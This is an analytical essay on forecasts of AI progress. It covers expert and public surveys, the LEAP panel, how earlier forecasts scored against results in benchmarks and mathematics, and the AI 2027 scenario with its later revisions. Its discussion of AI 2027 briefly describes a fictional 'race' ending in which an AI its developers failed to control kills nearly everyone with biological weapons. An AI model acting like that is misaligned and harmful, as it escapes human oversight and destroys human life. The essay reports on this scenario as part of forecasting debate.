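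Analysts make further choices when they turn the answers into one date. Each person gives three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes how analysts fit a smooth curve through each person's points and then combine the curves, and both steps depend on judgement. If half the respondents are sure AI will arrive around 2035 and the other half are sure it will take until 2150, the combined 50% date could fall in a period when nobody expects it to arrive.

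The 2047 date therefore comes from 1,714 people's answers to the question that produces the earlier dates. In its 2022 report, AI Impacts admitted that it was "biasedly" leaving the labour question out of its headline figure. People who cite only 2047 to show that researchers expect human-level AI by mid-century leave out half the results, as do sceptics who cite only 2116. Changes over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves because the wording of the questions stayed nearly the same. Between 2022 and 2023, one date moved 13 years earlier and the other 48, so it is fairly safe to conclude that researchers' timelines shortened.

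Answers about danger depend less on the wording. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about outcomes as bad as human extinction in four different ways. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. These answers are evidence against the idea that only company leaders and outsiders take the danger seriously. But a researcher can take it seriously and still expect advanced AI to take decades.

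### Who replies

The 2023 survey had a response rate of about 15%. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about risks from AI, so they may have ignored the invitation, and that their answers would have differed from those of the respondents. A reader commenting on the *2022 AI expert survey results* asked whether the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for warning about AI, had put some people off. Someone replied that there was no data on this kind of bias and no obvious way to measure it.

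Sarma and colleagues note that surveys may instead attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Either kind of selection could make the predicted dates too early, since people who think the subject is silly have little reason to fill out a questionnaire about it.

Forecasts depend on which group is surveyed. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk, most of them prominent in AI safety, estimated when there would be a 50% chance of AGI. Their median date was 2033. The date may be early partly because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI safety, and the same may be true of researchers who specialise in AGI.

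Pollsters who study the public can partly correct for an unrepresentative sample. When Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, it weighted the sample to match the census. There is no census of AI researchers' opinions to weight a sample against. Weighting also cannot show how people who did not reply would have answered.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to improve on occasional surveys with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and should run for three years. Its members include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company employees. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) reports that participants spend a median of 44 minutes on each monthly survey and write down their reasons. The institute can check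 the answers to many questions later and learn which groups forecast well.

In the survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. The survey used the strict definition given earlier, a system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% probability. Assuming that it happened, the median expert's middle date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% probability, and their middle date was 2047.

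People who quote 2050 often leave out that this date assumes AGI arrives this century. If there is an 80% chance that it does, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 given that assumption, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The conditional chance has to reach 62.5% for the overall chance to be 50%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. On a straight line between the experts' 50% and 75% dates, that happens in about 2057. This figure is rough because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

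LEAP's date also shows how hard it is to compare surveys. Its definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows the system to cost up to five times as much as a person, so it should be easier to meet than a standard of doing every task better and more cheaply. Yet the LEAP experts gave a later date for it than AI researchers gave in 2023 for the harder standard. The LEAP experts come from more fields, and the question had a different form. Comparison is harder still because a footnote in the institute's write-up describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on most non-physical work, a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

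The panel's averages hide wide disagreement. In 2025 the institute asked for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most confident quarter of experts said 81% and the least confident quarter said 30%. Wladawsky-Berger also reports that the top quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to make up half of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected a tenth.

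LEAP repeats its questions to the same people, so its results also show whether they change their minds. The institute twice asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average expert answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters moved further, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between superforecasters and experts therefore narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17 points within nine months, which is what we would expect if the superforecasters' doubt was a response to evidence rather than a dismissal of the subject as science fiction.

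### The question about 2030

LEAP's most quoted early result came from a question about how fast AI would progress by the end of 2030. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. According to the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

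The institute had not asked for those chances. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the problem, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out its consequences, distinguishing three questions:

- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice in 2030?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030?

The institute had asked for the percentage of the panel. In a footnote to its report, it described the question as asking about the panel's most common choice, and in the main text it presented the answers as if they were the experts' own probabilities of rapid progress.

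These questions can have quite different answers. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that the panel would recognise rapid progress 90% of the time but mistakenly see it in 20% of the cases where progress was slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If the expert has to predict the percentage of panelists instead, the best answer depends on the scoring rule. In a similar example, titotal calculated that the best answer would be about 35% under the institute's actual rule, which penalises the square of the error, and about 20% under a rule that penalises the absolute size of the error. Few people would work this out during a long survey.

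The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages and did not repeat the question at the end. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so it is impossible to know what the 23% measures.

After discussions with titotal, the institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that nobody can objectively score an answer about whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count the panel's votes in 2030. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking people to predict their peers' answers is useful when someone would stubbornly call progress rapid whatever happens. He also said that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error did not undermine the rest of the report.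 Wladawsky-Berger was still using the old reading in December 2025, when he wrote that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance".

The correction does not address Bouchard's other objection, that even the slow scenario is fairly fast. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030, although slowly and with occasional human help. Bouchard put the chance of AI having the scenario's abilities by then at less than one in a thousand. That estimate is extreme, but anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option to choose. Setting the lowest option so high may also have made respondents think that faster progress was normal.

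Respondents to the 2026 AGI question still had to predict the panel's opinion, but the wording clearly called for a probability, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities. A doubtful respondent might still expect AGI to arrive well before half the panel admits it has.

### The public expects slower progress

Surveys of dates suggest that the public expects advanced AI later than experts do, contrary to the view of some critics that experts are complacent and the public saw the danger first. In LEAP's 2026 wave, the public's median date for AI that succeeds at eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'. The public also expected AI to have a smaller effect on society by 2040 than either other group did.

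Anthropic found a wider gap between its own staff and the public. In surveys it published in October 2026 as "The AI expectations gap", 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so ignorance of current systems does not seem to explain the difference. Anthropic's employees may have seen better evidence, but they also stand to gain from rapid progress.

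People can expect slow progress in AI and still worry about it. In LEAP, 42% of the public thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Many people apparently expect AI to arrive later and do less good than experts expect. Polls showing public worry about AI are therefore poor evidence that the public expects the Singularity soon.

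The public's later dates are weak evidence against the idea that many researchers believe in short timelines but hide it to avoid professional embarrassment. Most people have no AI career to protect, so they should find it easier than researchers to name an early date. But they also know less about the technology, and they may find an early date just as embarrassing.

Polls of the public also vary in how they ask for a date. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey, first asked people whether AI would ever lead to machines that could do all jobs as well as humans. Only those who said yes chose a date, and the last option was "more than 20 years", so someone who expects such machines in 2050 would tick the same box as someone who expects them in 2150. The dates also leave out people who think such machines will never come.

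### Private beliefs and hurried answers

Researchers who fill in a confidential questionnaire need not fear ridicule from colleagues, so their answers are better evidence of private belief than speeches or interviews. But people may still prefer an answer that makes them feel sensible. Testing for social pressure would require comparing what a person wrote in private with what the same person said in public, and none of these surveys does that.

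LEAP asks panelists about other panelists, which could help here. A commenter on titotal's article pointed out that researchers often ask what other people think to get honest answers on sensitive subjects. Asking people for their own view as well would be even better. If most panelists gave rapid progress a 40% chance but thought the typical colleague would say 10%, that would suggest pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately doubt the group's apparent view but each thinks the others hold it. One change titotal suggested was to ask for people's own probabilities alongside their predictions about the panel, although the aim was to make the results clearer.

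It is also hard to know how much thought went into a predicted date. LEAP's 44 minutes are long for a survey but short for several forecasts about the future of technology. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, described his forecasts as "formal (if rushed)".

The answers about software tasks suggest that some people do not connect one forecast with the next. When the 2026 wave began, the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a human expert about an hour and a half. The median member of the public expected this to reach three hours by the end of the year, a doubling in about eight months. At that pace it would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, but the same group's median date for eight hours was 2037. Experts expected only slightly more than the public by the end of 2026, 3.4 hours, but their date for eight hours was seven years earlier. It seems likely that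 many members of the public answered the two questions separately without comparing them, though some may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown after 2026.

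## How forecasts of AI progress have scored against events

Many near-term AI forecasts, such as the following year's best score on a mathematics test, can now be checked, though a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050 cannot. If sceptics about AI are reasoning soundly, they should do about as well on these near-term questions as the forecasters they doubt. The more sceptical forecasters have mostly done worse at predicting what AI can do in tests and in mathematics. They have done better on some other technologies, and they were right that the economy would not change much so soon.

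### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

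By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Three of these concerned AI's scores on standard tests: MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. Another asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what happened:

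| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Most participants seem to have honestly thought a gold medal by 2025 very unlikely, so fear of ridicule does not explain these numbers well. They were competing for rewards, and superforecasters owe their reputation to being right, so anyone who privately expected the medal had good reason to give it a higher probability.

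### What one surprise is worth

Two standard rules turn a forecast probability into a penalty. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and the event happens, the Brier penalty is (1 − *p*)² and the log penalty is −ln *p*. If it does not happen, the penalties are *p*² and −ln(1 − *p*). Under both rules, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p* expects a Brier penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

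For the Olympiad question, the penalties work out as follows:

| Forecast | Brier, gold | Brier, no gold | Log, gold | Log, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.0005 | 3.77 | 0.023 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.0074 | 2.45 | 0.090 |

The experts did better under both rules, but neither group did well. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have had a Brier penalty of 0.25. The rules differ mostly in how they penalize near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. A forecaster who gave AI one chance in a thousand would have had a Brier penalty of 0.998, not much worse than the superforecasters', but a log penalty of 6.91.

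A single surprise is weak evidence about overall skill, because unlikely things sometimes happen to good forecasters. If someone correctly gives each of 38 unrelated events a 2.3% chance, there is still a 59% probability that at least one will happen. If no AI had won gold, the superforecasters would have beaten the experts by a tiny margin. Under the Brier rule, about 17 such non-events would make up for one gold medal.

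Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but the same advances in language models probably raised all four scores. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about one in 500 by the experts'. The superforecasters may have made one large mistake, about the speed of AI progress, that worsened their forecasts on every question that depended on it.

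### Equally accurate overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, not statistically significant. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

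The typical participant did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that these methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method and no evidence that it beat the trend method.

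Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and clean energy, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for these two climate technologies.

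The most accurate short-run forecasters did not agree about the long-term danger, and the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various long-run risks were all close to zero. The superforecasters' poor record of predicting AI test results is a reason to trust their AI forecasts less, but it does not show that people who fear extinction are right. A more relevant result is due in 2030, when the institute will check whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

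### The LEAP panel's near-term forecasts

People who joined the institute's later panel, LEAP, had seen ChatGPT and several years of rapid progress, but many still underestimated further progress. In late 2025 panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader objected that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, and the new model added only two. The jump was therefore less dramatic than it looked, but the score still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

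The panel's spring 2026 forecasts for METR's measure of software tasks went out of date even faster. All three groups expected between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this beat the public's forecast and came close to the other two groups' forecasts with more than seven months left in the year.

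Forecasts missed by more on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel's forecasts. The best AI score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When AI improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees the first rise and expects another two points will guess far too low.

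Other people avoided these mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people who mostly found it through the newsletter and social media posts of a group called AI Digest. Half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the results as follows:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
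|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, open-ended AI research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

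These forecasters predicted the FrontierMath result almost exactly, months before most of LEAP's panel underestimated it. Short timelines don't explain the difference, because within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, though that could be chance.

### A Millennium Prize Problem by 2030

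The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert said 20.4% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. The median superforecaster said 20.5% for 2030.

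AI had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems before the end of 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI published it with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with internal Claude models, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers "arguably the most famous open problem in all of mathematics".

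The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes the first attempt, in which OpenAI set a new model on all six open problems on 1 September. As many as 10,000 copies worked at once, for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at the company. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had spent nearly a year on related problems with Alpöge, questioned whether OpenAI's model had benefited from their work. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen that work before it was released, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The forecasts were just as wrong whoever deserves the credit.

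AI researchers had been much further off than LEAP's panel. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, their median date for such a solution was about 2054, but it took only 21 months. A forecaster with that median could still have allowed a 10% chance within a few years, but the typical researcher thought AI would more likely than not need almost another three decades. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

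AI also solved open problems beyond the two proofs. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counted 63% as full solutions and that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) covers another 49 open problems, which mathematicians and physicists had chosen as a harder successor to FrontierMath. It reports that ten were solved by the autumn, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. Todd had expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. These figures suggest there is one, since AI scored 94% on the first kind, but it was much too small to justify his forecast that AI had only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027.

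### Why the official answer may still be no

LEAP's question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which does not recognise a solution simply because a computer has checked it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out the steps:

1. A suitable outlet, normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute, publishes the solution.
2. At least two years pass, during which mathematicians examine it.
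3. The solution gains general acceptance among mathematicians around the world.
4. The institute decides whether to consider it in detail. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the problem's field.
5. The institute decides whether to award the prize, with no fixed deadline.

An AI proof would therefore need to appear in a journal by the end of 2028 to have any chance of recognition by the end of 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute's process was "deliberately unhurried". It accepts in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been "found and formally verified", but expects that reaching a rigorous human understanding of it will be arduous.

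These rules make the 20% forecasts harder to judge. A panelist who saw a 50% chance of AI producing a proof by 2028, and a 40% chance of the institute then recognising it by 2030, should have answered 20% despite being quite optimistic about the mathematics. The rules also mean that very low forecasts for 2027 will probably score very well, even those from people who were astonished in September 2026. If Todd's 7% was his answer to LEAP's question, it may officially count as slightly too high, although he calls it "woefully off".

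The delay cannot excuse the researchers' answer of 2054, however, because they were asked about solving a problem, not collecting the prize.

### Weighing a chief executive's word

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave AI a 40% chance of meeting the official terms by 2030, twice the panel's median. He explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

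He put the chance for 2027 at 2% because the rules require a two-year wait. He found little to base a longer-term rate on. Mathematicians had solved one problem in the 25 years since the prizes began, but many of the problems were much older, around a century on average by his estimate. He was unsure how much AI's success on mathematics tests told him about problems that had taken people decades of thought. He also noted that tasks that are very hard for people might be easier for a computer.

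In early 2025, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize problem. This remark influenced Mayland most, and part of his work was to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating.

Hassabis knew about unreleased systems, and outsiders could not check what he knew, so his credibility was part of the evidence. Considering it is different from dismissing a warning because of who gave it. The strength of his remark as evidence depends on how much more likely he would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that DeepMind is close, and thinks Hassabis would be four times as likely to say so if it were. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. If chief executives are just as likely to say such things when they are false, the remark should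 not change the forecast.

Hassabis was nearly right about the date, though a rival company did it first. Mayland had expected other panelists to give Hassabis's remark more weight. He offered two innocent reasons why they might not have. The prize rules may have kept their numbers low, and some panelists may never have seen the remark.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though he thought only slightly. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

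Revenue supports his case because it measures what customers pay for, and companies cannot raise it simply by training a model to pass a test. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the true figure was 5.7%.

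Todd found that some forecasts had not been too low. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. He had written that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". His own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

His verdict on company leaders is rather generous, since something that takes 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long as promised. If a leader expects AGI in four years, it could take twelve at the same ratio, or no more than five if delays never exceed a year. The forecasts that have come due so far cover periods too short to show which pattern is more likely.

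### Would other questions have given another verdict?

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion. This small website, with no named author, collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction of the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses included predictions by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code, by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and by Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

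The results differ partly because the website counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd treats it as a small error. But the choice of predictions matters more. A list of the loudest claims will over-represent people who promised too much. LEAP's questions are less open to that objection because researchers wrote them before anyone knew the answers. But many of them concern tests, which AI companies train their models to do well on.

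Todd also chose which results to discuss, and he had already argued publicly that AGI might arrive by 2030. But the underestimates do not depend on his selection, since they also appear in the 2022 tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute designed, and in AI Impacts' survey of researchers. Some forecasters, however, expected too much progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. They later revised the figure to about 75%.

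The forecasts' scores would change most if the questions were about how people use AI rather than what it can do. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the main evidence against this view, while GDP and employment data so far support it.

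Mayland drew a similar distinction when he forecast the spread of driverless taxis. He argued that AI's abilities grow faster than companies can put them to use, because companies still have to build the cars and satisfy regulators city by city. Driverless taxis provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland assumed that this share would double every year, reaching about 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, whereas the median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. If he is right, the superforecasters' cautious forecasts may prove more accurate on questions about the economy than they did on mathematics.

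## AI 2027: one warning followed from publication to late 2026

AI 2027 is an almost month-by-month story about how AI might overtake humanity within a few years. Its forecasters included many numerical predictions, graded them against events and publicly changed their dates, first to later years and then to earlier ones. Few other warnings about AI have left such a full record of what the forecasters believed at each point and how other people responded.

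### The scenario of 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like" on the forum LessWrong. He forecast each of the next five years in turn, basing each forecast on the one before. He expected chatbots that people found fun but erratic, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and AI assistants in everyday use by 2026. All of this has happened, some of it earlier than he expected. He also expected AI to match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. His largest error in the other direction was expecting AI to make propaganda more effective than it has.

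According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 scenario almost entirely from intuition. Its success is a large part of why people listened to his next scenario, AI 2027. However, many people speculated about AI in 2021, and readers naturally went back to a scenario that had come true. The 2021 scenario also covered only the easier part of the subject, the steady growth of a technology and its effects on society. Kokotajlo considered AI 2027 more speculative because its last part describes an intelligence explosion.

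### What AI 2027 predicted

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April, predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Its scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. In 2027 AI takes over all of the company's programming, then its research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

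AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues with an AI whose goals it has failed to control, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, people regain control, but a small group of executives and officials holds most of the power.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* is earlier than its writers' median forecasts. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write the scenario, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

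A forecaster's most likely year can easily come before their median year. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread over later years and never. The most likely year is 2027, but the total does not pass 50% until 2029. Writing a scenario step by step can make the date earlier still. For example, a story might need three breakthroughs in a row, each of which will most likely take six months but takes a year on average because some delays are very long. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will place the third breakthrough 18 months away, although the average wait for all three is three years.

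### Its reception and its critics

AI 2027 reached people whom such forecasts seldom reach. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, recommended it. But Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told the New York Times that the scenario did not seem grounded in scientific evidence.

The blogger titotal published the most detailed technical criticism of AI 2027 that June. AI 2027's timeline model extended METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, infinitely many doublings take *T*(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*T* months. With a first doubling of four and a half months, AI in the model can complete tasks of any length in under four years, almost regardless of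 whether today's limit is a minute or a day. titotal argued that there was little evidence for this curve, and that a graph its authors had circulated did not match their own model.

AI 2027 argues that the curve will steepen because AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, at which point the measure becomes infinite. This is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen at some point, but it doesn't establish when, which is what titotal disputed. The forecasters conceded that the graph was wrong. The correction happened to help them, because by early 2026 AI's task lengths were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve and only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken one.

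Other critics doubted the intelligence explosion itself. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company that added a million automated researchers but no chips might not go much faster. The wiki page *ai 2027* reprints a reply from Alexander's blog. According to that reply, about half of AI's progress since 2020 had come from better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast on a fixed stock of chips, overall progress would be five times as fast. But that calculation assumes the tenfold improvement, which the critics thought a shortage of chips for experiments might prevent. The same disagreement returned in November 2026.

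### Later dates, then earlier ones

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his forecast for AGI was now "around 2030". Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, responded that the project should change its name. On 22 November the authors added a note to their website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median forecasts had been somewhat later. In January The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had pushed back the forecast date of humanity's possible destruction.

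In December the team published a new model with three stages. The first extends METR's trend to estimate when AI could replace all of a company's programmers. In the second, AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. The third follows AI as it improves itself. An intelligence explosion occurs only if the AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and in some simulations the self-improvement tapers off.

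This model put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributed most of the change to better modelling, particularly of how much AI speeds up research before it can do the whole job, and less to new evidence. The later dates therefore mainly corrected a mistake, and critics of the old model could reasonably feel vindicated. Eli Lifland, who led much of the forecasting, had already distrusted the old model's output. It gave December 2028 for a superhuman programmer, but his own median was 2030 because he suspected there were errors he had not found.

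In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. New models had continued METR's trend, and Kokotajlo now thought that task lengths were doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. He also lowered the length of task that he thought AI would have to complete to replace all programmers, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so on a simple extrapolation that judgement alone brought his date forward by about six months.

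| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman programmer (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 | – |
| January 2026 | AI replaces all of a company's programmers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
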